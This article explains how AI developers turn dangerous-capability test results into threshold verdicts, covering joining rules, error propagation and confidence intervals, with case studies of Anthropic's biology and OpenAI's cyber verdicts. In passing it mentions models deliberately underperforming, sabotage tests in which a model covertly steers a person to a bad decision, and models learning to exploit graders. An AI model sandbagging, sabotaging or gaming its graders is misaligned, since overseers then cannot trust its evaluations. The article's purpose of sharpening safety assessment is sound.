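# Compositional reasoning in multi-step dangerous-capability assessments

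## What does a dangerous-capability assessment decide, and through which steps?

In a dangerous-capability assessment, an AI developer, a government institute or an outside tester determines whether an AI model has a capability that could enable severe harm. Assessors look mostly at help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, at offensive cyber operations, and at the automation of AI research. Before running any tests, they describe how the harm could come about. Decisions about safeguards and release depend on their final verdict.

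In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities because training can produce skills that nobody intended. They proposed, as a rule of thumb, that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it fails to behave as intended. They also expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities. Assessors of such a scenario have to combine many smaller judgements, and they can make mistakes in combining them even when each judgement looks sound.

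### The verdict and its terms

An evaluation is a structured test of a model, such as a set of virology questions or a simulated network to break into. An assessment is larger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes a variety of evaluations followed by an analysis that adds expert judgement and context. The assessor then compares the outcome with a capability threshold, a level of capability that a developer or authority fixes in advance and at which it requires stronger safeguards. Companies usually publish their thresholds in a "frontier AI safety framework", which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) typically consists of if-then commitments: if a model reaches this level, then the developer takes these measures. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example,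 distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open unprecedented ones. (OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported, so the levels may change.)

An assessment concludes that the model reaches the threshold, that it does not, or that the assessor cannot rule it out. OpenAI has reached all three verdicts in cybersecurity. It placed earlier models at High rather than Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical for its Astra model, and less than a month later, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

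"Cannot rule out" exists because the other two verdicts need different evidence. An assessor needs positive evidence of a capability to say that a model reaches a threshold, and good grounds for believing the capability is absent to say that it does not. Suppose a developer requires 95% confidence before it declares a threshold not reached, and the evidence supports only 80%. The model probably lacks the capability, but the developer cannot rule it out. A cautious developer will then act much as if the model had reached the threshold. In August, OpenAI tightened its security controls around Astra and paused internal work that did not yet meet them, before it had determined whether Astra reached the threshold.

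The claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is called an inability claim. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) phrase it as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A model that could do X but refuses, or is blocked by a filter, does not meet this condition. Developers use inability claims in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Goemans and colleagues call inability the simplest and best understood such argument, and in 2024 they observed that developers largely relied on it, explicitly or implicitly.

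A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to bring it out, and any inability claim has to address both possibilities. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. How much elicitation is enough depends on the adversary. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to aim for what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources, which can mean testing a special version of the model that seldom refuses. It also suggests leaving a margin, because users often find better techniques within months of a release.

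Some thresholds concern what a model can do alone, and others concern what it adds to a person's abilities. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of success. Testers measure it by comparing a group that has access to the model with a group that has, for example, only the internet. If 10 of 50 novices complete a task with the internet alone and 20 of 50 complete it with both (invented numbers again), the uplift is 20 percentage points. The figure depends on the comparison group as much as on the model. Trained biologists might show far less uplift, or more, from the same model.

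### From a graph of capabilities to one probability

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) divide the reasoning from tests to a conclusion into four steps in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. The paper is about AI systems that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, but they think the same steps apply to most dangerous-capability evaluations.

The assessor first draws a graph in which each point is a capability and each arrow is a dependency or influence between two capabilities. The arrows never form a loop, which makes it a directed acyclic graph, so the assessor can trace how simpler skills contribute to the capability of concern, which Balesni and colleagues label C1. Next, the assessor chooses tasks that measure the capabilities in the graph, and one task may cover several. The assessor then runs the tests and turns each result into a probability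 that the model can solve the task. Finally, the assessor combines these into an overall probability that the model has C1.

To illustrate the assessment's last step, suppose a harmful project has three steps, each requiring a different capability. From test results, testers estimate a model's chance of success at 0.8 on step 1 and 0.5 on each of steps 2 and 3. If the project needs all three steps, and success on one doesn't affect the chance of success on the others, the model's chance of completing it is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20.

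The shape of the graph determines whether multiplication is the right rule. Suppose the model can also try step 2 a second way, which has a 0.4 chance of working whether or not the first way works. Step 2 now fails only if both ways fail. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so step 2 has a 0.70 chance of success and the whole project has a 0.28 chance. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that users may also supply some capabilities themselves, or outsource them to other people or AI systems. If the user can reliably carry out step 3, that step drops out of the original calculation and the project's chance of success doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, though the model's test scores are the same in each case.

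The word "probability" is ambiguous here. A probability of 0.5 can mean that the model solves the task in half of its attempts, or that the assessor thinks it as likely as not that the model can solve the task at all. Balesni and colleagues write of the probability that a model "can solve" a task, which allows both readings. The difference matters in practice because a model that succeeds half the time plainly has the capability to some degree, and an attacker may be able to try again.

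Balesni and colleagues say that evaluators usually do not define the graph or assign probabilities explicitly. Similarly, Goemans and colleagues say that current safety techniques involve implicit arguments that the whole system is safe. Without a written argument, results are harder to check. Two experts can agree on every score but reach different verdicts, and neither can find where their reasoning differs.

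There is a serious case against putting numbers on the argument. Goemans and colleagues set out their argument claim by claim but chose a qualitative risk threshold, because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a quantitative one and that tying test results to it would suggest a rigour that does not exist. Their concern about precise figures is fair, but uncertainty still compounds across the premises of a verbal argument. If an assessor finds each of ten independent premises "very likely", at about 0.9, the chance that all ten are true is only about 0.35.

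### The task chain and the inference chain

An assessment contains two chains. The task chain consists of the actions that a model or its user must complete to cause the harm, such as the three steps of the harmful project. The inference chain consists of the judgements that lead an assessor from test results to a verdict, such as the ten premises in the sum above.

Take the three-step project again. On the task chain the model has a 0.20 chance of getting to the end, and suppose that the developer has set its threshold at 0.30. The assessor would like to conclude that the model falls short. That conclusion needs premises, meaning judgements that must be true for the verdict to follow:

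- the three steps cover every practical route to the harm;
- the test tasks are as hard as the real steps, and no harder;
- the testers elicited something close to the model's best performance.

If the assessor gives each of the three premises a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Doubt is one minus the probability that a premise or conclusion is true, so the doubt in the argument is about 0.27.

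The assessor multiplies three numbers in both cases, but making the chain longer has opposite effects on the case for safety. A fourth task step with a success rate of 0.5 would halve the estimated danger, from 0.20 to 0.10. A fourth premise at 0.9 in the inference chain would lower confidence in safety from 0.73 to 0.66. A reader who sees multiplied probabilities in an assessment therefore first needs to know whether they belong to a task chain or an inference chain.

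The figure of 0.73 is the chance that the argument holds, but the model may fall short of the threshold even if the argument is bad. For instance, if the testers overlooked a second route to the harm, the model might be unable to complete that one either. The chance that the inability claim is true is therefore at least 0.73, and the assessor cannot say how much higher it is without further evidence.

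Both chains share the premise that the listed steps are the right ones. The Frontier Model Forum's "bottleneck assessment" depends heavily on this premise. Experts name a step they believe blocks the harm, and testers check whether the model can get a person past it. If it cannot, the chance of completing that step is close to zero, and so is the product of the chances for all the steps, however well the model does on the others. This method can support an inability claim with little testing, but it fails if the experts chose the wrong step. The Forum gives the example of a model that does badly at devising new biological threats but still helps an attacker in ways that nobody tested. It also warns that an attacker could combine two models with complementary strengths to pass a bottleneck that neither model could get them past alone.

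In its alternative, the threat simulation, people carry out large segments of a scenario from end to end, with and without the model. This is close to an end-to-end test, in which the model or its user attempts the whole task without help between steps. Such a test removes the need for the premise about bottlenecks, but the assessor still has to argue that the simulation resembles the real scenario.

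Concluding that a model reaches a threshold usually requires fewer premises than concluding that it doesn't. Once a model has completed a realistic version of the whole task, testers don't have to show that they tried hard enough or that their list of routes was complete. To claim that a model can't do the task, they need to show both, and they also need assurance that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

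### Conditional probability and independence

The products so far all relied on the steps, or the premises, having no bearing on one another. Often they do. Suppose that testers try a model on 100 different targets. On each target they score step 1, and then they score step 2 from a starting point that they have prepared, so that the model can attempt step 2 even where it failed step 1. These are the invented results:

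| | Passes step 2 | Fails step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes step 1** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Fails step 1** | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Over all targets the model passes step 2 half the time. Among the 60 targets where it passed step 1, it passes step 2 on 45, or 75%. That second figure is a conditional probability: the probability of one thing given that another is true. The general rule for two steps uses it:

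P(both steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1)

Here that gives 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, which matches the 45 targets in the table. The overall rate for step 2 can replace the conditional rate only if success at each step is independent, meaning that learning that one step succeeded doesn't change the probability that the other did. Using the overall rate here would give 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, which understates the model's chance of completing both steps by a third.

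The likely reason for such a pattern is that some targets are easy throughout and others hard throughout. This is a common cause, a single fact that makes several steps succeed or fail together, and premises can share one too. Two independent premises, each with a 0.9 chance of being true, are both true with a chance of 0.81, but if a single fact settles both, the chance is 0.90. An assessor who overlooks a common cause will therefore underrate the danger on the task chain and the strength of the argument on the inference chain. Dependence can also lower the chance that all steps succeed, as when a model uses most of its budget on step 1 and has little left for step 2. On either chain, the assumption of independence needs its own support.

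### Forward and backward

An assessor can work through either chain forward or backward. Working forward means using the success rates of the steps to estimate how likely the whole task is to succeed, or using the premises to estimate how likely the conclusion is to be true. All the calculations above worked forward. Forward propagation means working out, in the same direction, how error or doubt in the steps changes the conclusion.

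Assessors can work backward from a threshold for the whole task to a warning level for each step. Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards once a model has a 10% chance of completing a four-step task. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the model reaches that threshold when it succeeds at each step about 56% of the time, since 0.56⁴ ≈ 0.10.

On an inference chain, the same move is called backward allocation, which divides the doubt allowed in the conclusion among the premises. A required confidence of 95% leaves 5% of doubt. If three independent premises share it equally, each must reach about 98.3%, well above the 90% in the earlier example. The shares can also be unequal. If the best available evidence for the premise about elicitation supports only 96% confidence, the other two can compensate by reaching about 99.5% each. If it supports only 94%, the conclusion cannot reach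 95% even when the other two premises are certain, and the assessor has to find better evidence about elicitation or a different argument.

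## How do published assessments get from test results to a verdict?

In the 2026 assessments described here, developers argue in words and put no probabilities on their premises. To check a verdict, a reader has to reconstruct the inference chain from the published results, the threshold definition and a few sentences of explanation. The hardest part to find is usually the joining rule, which the assessor uses to turn several results into one verdict.

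The Frontier Model Forum's account of industry practice describes an order of work but no rule for turning results into a verdict. Developers often begin with a relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one they have already judged. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model that was safe enough to release, they can stop there. If it doesn't, they carry out a bottleneck assessment, and if no bottleneck remains, a threat simulation. In practice they may do these in parallel. The Forum leaves the verdict to expert judgement and accepts any method that rigorously links it to the results.

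### Joining rules

Suppose that a developer runs three tests, each with a limit of 70 out of 100, and that a model scores 90, 75 and 40. These invented results lead to different verdicts under different rules:

| Joining rule | Working | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test over its limit | Tests 1 and 2 are over | Yes |
| All tests over their limits | Test 3 is under | No |
| Weighted score, equal weights | (90 + 75 + 40) ÷ 3 = 68.3 | No |
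| Weighted score, half the weight on test 1 | 45 + 18.75 + 10 = 73.75 | Yes |
| Expert judgement on the whole | Depends on how much test 3 matters | Either |

The right rule depends on how the harm comes about. "Any one" makes sense if each test represents a separate route to the harm, and "all" makes sense if each represents a step that an attacker cannot skip or get done elsewhere. A weighted score makes sense only if strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another, so it would be a poor choice if every attacker had to complete the step that test 3 measures. Adding a test can make a "reached" verdict more likely under the "any one" rule but never less likely, while under the "all" rule it can make that verdict less likely but never more likely.

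Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* combines "any" and "all" in a more structured scheme. The company, which tests the security risks of AI systems, sorts its tests by difficulty, runs each several times and plots the model's success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which this curve crosses a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%. If a model succeeds in 95%, 60%, 12% and 2% of attempts at levels 1 to 4 (invented figures again), a 10% cut-off puts it just past level 3, and a 50% cut-off puts it between levels 2 and 3.

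Irregular then compares the model's levels with sets of minimum requirements. Each set describes a combination of skills that would be enough to carry out the attack, and the model poses the risk if it meets every requirement in at least one set. In the three-test example, if the skills in tests 1 and 2 were enough for one route, the model would reach the threshold despite scoring 40 on test 3. An outsider can check the verdict if the sets are right. Irregular leaves writing the sets to separate work on each threat.

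### Anthropic's verdicts on chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds in this field. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon, from design to use.

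A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. In its card of June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September contains the same pair of verdicts on the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1. For CB-1, Anthropic compared the models' scores on automated tests with marks that it calls benchmarks of notable capability:

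| Test | Mark | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | All 10 targets | 2 | 1 |

(Anthropic updated the image test between the two cards. On the new version Mythos 5 scores 0.59.)

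Both models reach CB-1 under an "any one" rule and neither does under an "all" rule, but Anthropic applied neither rule. It explained in June that it would class Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, because the model was generally stronger than earlier ones for which it hadn't ruled out CB-1, and because the trials with human experts had given strong results. The automated scores lent "some support". Anthropic also set aside the 0.77, which was lower than an older model's 0.81, on the grounds that Mythos 5 writes shorter answers and skips small steps that earn points. It therefore used its judgement to override a precise limit, in favour of the more cautious verdict.

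CB-2 was harder to judge, and Anthropic called its June verdict "much less clear and obvious" than for previous models, placing Mythos 5 near the border. The strongest evidence that the model had reached CB-2 came from an exercise in planning a defence of crops against an imagined engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to write a plan. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

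Anthropic weighed this against the weaknesses that experts found in red teaming, where they tried to use the model for harmful projects. The model seldom produced new ideas, recovered badly from critical errors, and made first plans that were too optimistic. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace most kinds of world-class expert, though it might now do so in a few areas.

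As a bottleneck argument, this would be that developing a new weapon requires original ideas and the model cannot supply them, so it cannot replace the expert. But Anthropic also wrote that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. Those teams might have original ideas of their own. The argument therefore needs a premise, which Anthropic did not state, about which parts of the expert's work the model must take over to count as a substitute.

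The wording of the threshold matters a lot because a model can raise a team's chance of success without replacing anyone on it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks changes to companies' terms, an earlier version of the policy described CB-2 as helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, but its June finding about expert teams would be harder to reconcile with "not reached" under the older wording.

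By September the evidence for the verdict was slightly stronger. When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Red-team experts also rated the model's uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Anthropic noted that no expert had yet given any model a 4.

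A 4 on this scale is close to the definition of CB-2, so it could serve as a joining rule. But Anthropic didn't say that a 4 would decide the verdict, or how many experts would have to give one. With so few raters, that number could change the verdict. Two of the three chemistry experts compared Mythos 5.1 to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and the third gave it a 0. Their median rating is 3 and their average is 2.

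The automated tests could no longer justify a "not reached" verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic used two for this threshold, one on designing and predicting the behaviour of RNA sequences and one on a harmless virus used in gene therapy. It described both as measuring something necessary for the capability but not sufficient, so failing one is a reason to say that a model lacks the capability, while passing shows much less. Mythos 5.1 passed the mark on the virus test and scored above the 90th percentile of 57 human participants on RNA prediction. The verdict therefore depended on the experts' reports of weak ideas, poor strategic judgement, misread literature and badly calibrated plans.

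Anthropic also had some doubt about those reports, because the experts had mostly worked with an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked its trained refusals. Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were worse in that version. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its verdict, with modestly lower confidence. It gave no figures for its confidence before or after the change.

According to the June card, Anthropic's subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post created under the policy, makes the final determination. Anthropic had not found that either model reached CB-2, but it still added filters that restrict advanced biology research in the general-use versions of both. The filters reduce the harm a mistaken verdict could do, but they do not protect against a thief who obtains the model itself. Anthropic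 acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of stealing it.

### Verdicts that depend on earlier verdicts

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, both in September, and Haiku 5.5, in October. It treats all three as CB-1 and none as CB-2, according to the assessment summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). It reported that Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and that expert red teaming found no improvement on the disqualifying weaknesses.

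Anthropic argued that Sonnet 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds because Opus 5.5 does not reach them and Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most of its tests. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, because it is not among the company's most capable models. The company estimated that Haiku 5.5 is less able to help develop new biological weapons than several models it had already placed below CB-2.

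This is the Forum's relative capability assessment, and its strength depends on how consistently the older model outperforms the newer one. When Anthropic ruled out the automated AI research threshold for Claude Sonnet 5 in an earlier card, it could say the model was weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Being behind on "most tests" is less convincing, because the new model may still be ahead on the skill that matters. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA test, but Anthropic responded that Haiku 5.5 struggled to turn its predictions into new designs and did badly on long, open-ended research tasks.

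These comparisons also make several verdicts depend on the assessment of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic justified its verdict on Opus 5.5 partly by the model's similarity to Mythos 5.1, and its verdicts on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 by comparison with the stronger models. If the experts underestimated Mythos 5.1, because they used it badly or worked with a poor version of it, much of the case for the later verdicts fails too.

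The same documents are more explicit about the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic says that a model meets it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. Under this "any one" rule, Anthropic has to rule out both conditions to conclude that a model has not reached the threshold.

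Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with Mythos 5.1 to judge whether the model could replace them, and it did not seem close to doing so. To judge whether AI was accelerating progress, Anthropic cited the trend in an index of model capability and some internal measures, and found no sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI. The findings of METR, an outside testing organisation, were consistent with this. But Anthropic withheld many of the internal measures from the public version of its risk report, so most readers cannot check that part of the argument.

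The Opus 5.5 assessment introduced a stated cut-off. The model scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and Anthropic said it would expect a model able to replace its researchers to reach 85%. The summary does not explain how Anthropic chose 85%, but readers can still compare later scores with it. If a later model reaches 90%, one of the published reasons for saying "not reached" will no longer apply.

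### OpenAI's move from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity also has two alternative conditions. A model must be able either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

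On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra, citing internal evaluations from the preceding days and the assessments of experts. It called the evaluations preliminary and published no scores. It reasoned simply that Astra had performed too well for the company to keep claiming that the model was incapable. Because OpenAI didn't say how well Astra had performed, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had just passed some internal limit or had gone far beyond it.

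By 1 September, OpenAI had more results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included these vulnerabilities, so it built another set from 20 serious ones disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this set than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then directed Astra at a browser and an operating system, both well defended. In each, it found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

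OpenAI moves from these results to the verdict in one sentence, which says that its investigation "all together" led it to conclude that Astra meets the threshold. It doesn't say which of the two conditions Astra met. Its summary of the finding closely follows the condition about unknown flaws, but if that was the basis, the announcement supports it weakly on two points. The condition requires success in *many* systems, but the announcement describes a browser and an operating system. The condition also rules out human intervention, but the announcement doesn't explain how much the experts helped in the assessments they led. OpenAI left further results to the system card that it published at launch. Neither announcement identifies who made the decision.

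These gaps matter less than similar gaps would in a claim that a model lacks a capability, because testers saw Astra do much of what the threshold describes. If the verdict was wrong, the company imposed stricter safeguards than it needed to. A mistake in its further conclusion that those safeguards made release safe would be more dangerous, but that conclusion rests on separate premises.

### Do the reports support the verdicts?

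The best-known criticism of these documents comes from Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, went through the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the other, yet OpenAI placed it just short of its High threshold and didn't say how it had reached that conclusion. DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned limits for many tests but mostly did not say what they meant or which tests the verdict depended on. (He also thought that poor elicitation made many of the scores too low.)

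He asked the companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and thought that this should be easy.

Anthropic has largely met the first request for its strongest models. Its June card lists the main evidence for and against CB-2 and identifies the weaknesses that decided the verdict, and its September card includes the scale that the experts used. In some areas the complaint no longer applies, because the companies have stopped claiming that their models lack the capability. Anthropic treats its recent models as CB-1, and OpenAI has declared Astra Critical.

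Anthropic's use of comparisons has improved as well. In 2025, Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic kept describing Claude Sonnet 4 as less capable than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic thought might have dangerous capabilities. A model can be weaker than a dangerous model and still be dangerous. In 2026, Anthropic compared Sonnet 5.5 with a model that it had placed below the relevant threshold. This inference holds if the earlier verdict was right and Sonnet 5.5 is weaker in the respects that matter.

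The criticism that developers do not say what would change their verdicts mostly holds. Anthropic does not say how original a model's ideas would have to be for it to reach CB-2, and OpenAI has not said what result would have turned "cannot rule out" into "not reached". The 85% mark is an exception. Some published limits have also changed between documents, and outsiders cannot use a limit to predict a verdict if it changes. On the DNA-screening test, Anthropic defined "high concern" in June as evading every screening method for at least one of the ten targets. In September it changed the definition to meeting all the criteria for all ten targets on every method, which is much harder to reach. Neither limit decided a verdict, and Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the scores reflect real biological success.

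Some critics accept a company's verdict but distrust how the company reached it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought that Anthropic was right to release that model under its existing protections in February 2026, but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the next major model right.

### Why developers fall back on judgement

A team at Anthropic tried and failed to find a formula for getting from test results to a verdict, as Duvenaud (2024) described in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*. The team wanted to be able to say that hacking became a concern once a model had a certain level of hacking skill plus certain levels of planning and social engineering. "Combining these just became really a big mess," Duvenaud said, and the team felt it could not defend the resulting arguments.

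With three skills and five levels of each, there are 125 possible profiles, and the developer must be able to tell which side of the threshold each one falls on. Whether a model with excellent hacking and poor planning is more dangerous than one that is fair at both depends on the attack, the target and what the user can contribute. Few of the 125 profiles belong to a model that anyone has been able to study.

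After months of work, the team gave up on combining separate skills and built four tests of sabotage in fairly realistic settings. One tested whether a model could steer a person to a bad decision without arousing suspicion. Some of the tests included oversight, so those tests measured skill and safeguards together. The team then used the success rates from single interactions to simulate the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year of use, and worked backward to set a limit for the test.

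Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model will have 200,000 independent interactions in a year and that the developer accepts a 1% chance of at least one successful sabotage. The success rate per interaction must then stay below about 1 in 20 million. This limit follows from the risk the developer accepts, a justification that the added-up skill levels lacked. Duvenaud still thought the tests were toys in important respects and was not sure they captured the hard part of a real attack, such as waiting for the right moment.

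Developers have other reasons to prefer an overall judgement. Anthropic argues that automated tests are time-limited and designed to bring out particular skills, so they may miss both the risk from general improvements that make research more productive and the difficulties of using a model in a real laboratory. Fixed limits also become outdated quickly. In Anthropic's June comparison, every model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward passed the mark on the gene-therapy virus test, one of the two automated tests for CB-2, yet Anthropic judged that even the strongest, Mythos 5, had not reached CB-2. An "any one" rule would have put all of them over the threshold. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's article defended Anthropic's very high limits on similar grounds, arguing that the tests of the time required neither long memory nor continued learning and so were weak evidence of practical usefulness.

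These are good reasons not to rely on a formula alone, but a developer should still explain how it will reach its judgment. An expert panel can consider evidence that nobody anticipated, but it can also explain away an unwelcome result. Outsiders can hardly tell which has happened when the company that hopes to release the model also decides what counts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, and making clear who is accountable for the decision.

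A developer could go further and commit to decision rules before testing. For instance, Anthropic could announce that it will treat the next model as CB-2 if two experts rate it 4, or if non-specialists again beat specialists in the crop exercise, and that it will publish its reasons if it departs from these rules. Experts would still judge every plan and idea, but readers would know in advance which findings should change the verdict.

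## How do errors made in testing carry through to the verdict?

Even when a developer fixes its decision rules in advance, some of the test results it applies them to will be wrong. An error that makes the model look weaker than it is can produce a false "not reached" verdict, while one that makes it look stronger usually leads only to unneeded safeguards. Either error changes the verdict only if it is larger than the gap between the result and the threshold.

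Verdicts used to have a wide margin for testing error. In an example protocol for testing autonomous models, METR proposed, as a deliberately cautious starting point, that a model scoring below one hour on its scale of task length was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. Because that limit was so low, testers could underrate a model somewhat and still reach the right verdict. METR now estimates that the strongest models score many hours, so developers can no longer use that argument for them.

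### Too few runs

A model can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. METR found large differences between repeated runs even with the same agent and prompt. It runs every task six times for its best-known measure, which is explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Take a model that succeeds in 2 of 20 independent runs (all the numbers in this part are invented unless a source is named). The observed rate is 10%, but models with quite different true rates could have produced the same result. Testers can find the range of plausible rates with the exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 95% confidence it has two limits:

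- the lower limit is the true rate at which 2 or more successes in 20 runs would have a 2.5% chance;
- the upper limit is the true rate at which 2 or fewer successes would have a 2.5% chance.

If a model succeeds in 2 of 20 runs, the observed rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2% to 31.7%. With 10 successes in 100 runs, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 4.9% and 17.6%. If the threshold is 20%, the developer can say "not reached" after 100 runs but only "cannot rule out" after 20.

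The sum is simpler when the model never succeeds. A model with a true success rate of p fails N independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

After N failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on a model's success rate is about 3/N, or 3% after 100 failures. This one-sided limit puts the whole 5% on the high side, which is the side that matters for safety. A two-sided interval gives an upper limit of about 3.7/N. The approximation is inaccurate for small N. If a model fails a task six times out of six, the exact one-sided limit is 39%, so it might still complete the task in more than a third of attempts.

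Even a 3% success rate may be too high. A model with a success rate at the upper limit has, by definition, a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 runs. If attempts are easy to repeat and failures go unnoticed, an attacker could well succeed where the testers saw 100 failures.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about a whole field. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If testers run ten tasks six times each and see 60 failures, 3/N gives an upper limit of 5% on the success rate. But if each task gives the same result every time, they have only ten independent results, and the limit is 26%.

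Chance can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is. When success is rare, a short test will often miss it. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 36% chance of failing all of 20 runs. The effect on the verdict depends on the decision rule. Under METR's protocol, a developer that wants 95% confidence must repeat the tests until the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. Too little data therefore leads to caution. The protocol also requires a correction for stopping early, because a developer that checks the interval after every round gets several chances at a lucky result.

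METR did not think that moving from 95% to 99% confidence would help much, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place. Similarly, more runs don't remove the errors below, and can make a wrong figure look precise.

### Wrong scoring

Testers often use a program or another AI model to grade runs. Such a grader has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it passes, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. The rate it reports mixes real successes with false passes:

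observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reports 8% success, the true rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5%. In 1,000 runs, about 35 are real successes, of which the grader passes 32. It also passes 48 of the 965 failures, so most of its 80 passes are false. Without the correction, the model's success rate would appear more than twice as high as it is. A grader that misses many real successes but seldom passes a failure makes the rate appear too low.

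The correction depends on the grader's error rates, which testers also have to estimate. Say they checked the grader on 100 failed runs and it wrongly passed five. The estimated specificity is 0.95, but the exact interval runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. If specificity is 0.98, the corrected success rate is about 7%. At 0.92 it is zero, and below that it is negative, which is impossible. If the threshold is 5%, the testers cannot tell which side of it the model is on, even though the formula gave a precise-looking 3.5%.

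The problem is worst when success is rare. Testers are then subtracting a false-pass rate of about 5% from an observed pass rate of 8%, and a small error in the false-pass rate is large compared with the difference. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less here, because lowering the assumed sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the estimated success rate only from 3.5% to 4%.

The error rates can also change from one model to the next. A grader that was right about 95% of an older model's failures may do much worse with a model that has learned to exploit it. When there are few passes, having people read all of them and a sample of the failures is safer than relying on the formula. METR similarly searches for suspicious runs both automatically and by hand, then has several people review the ones it has flagged.

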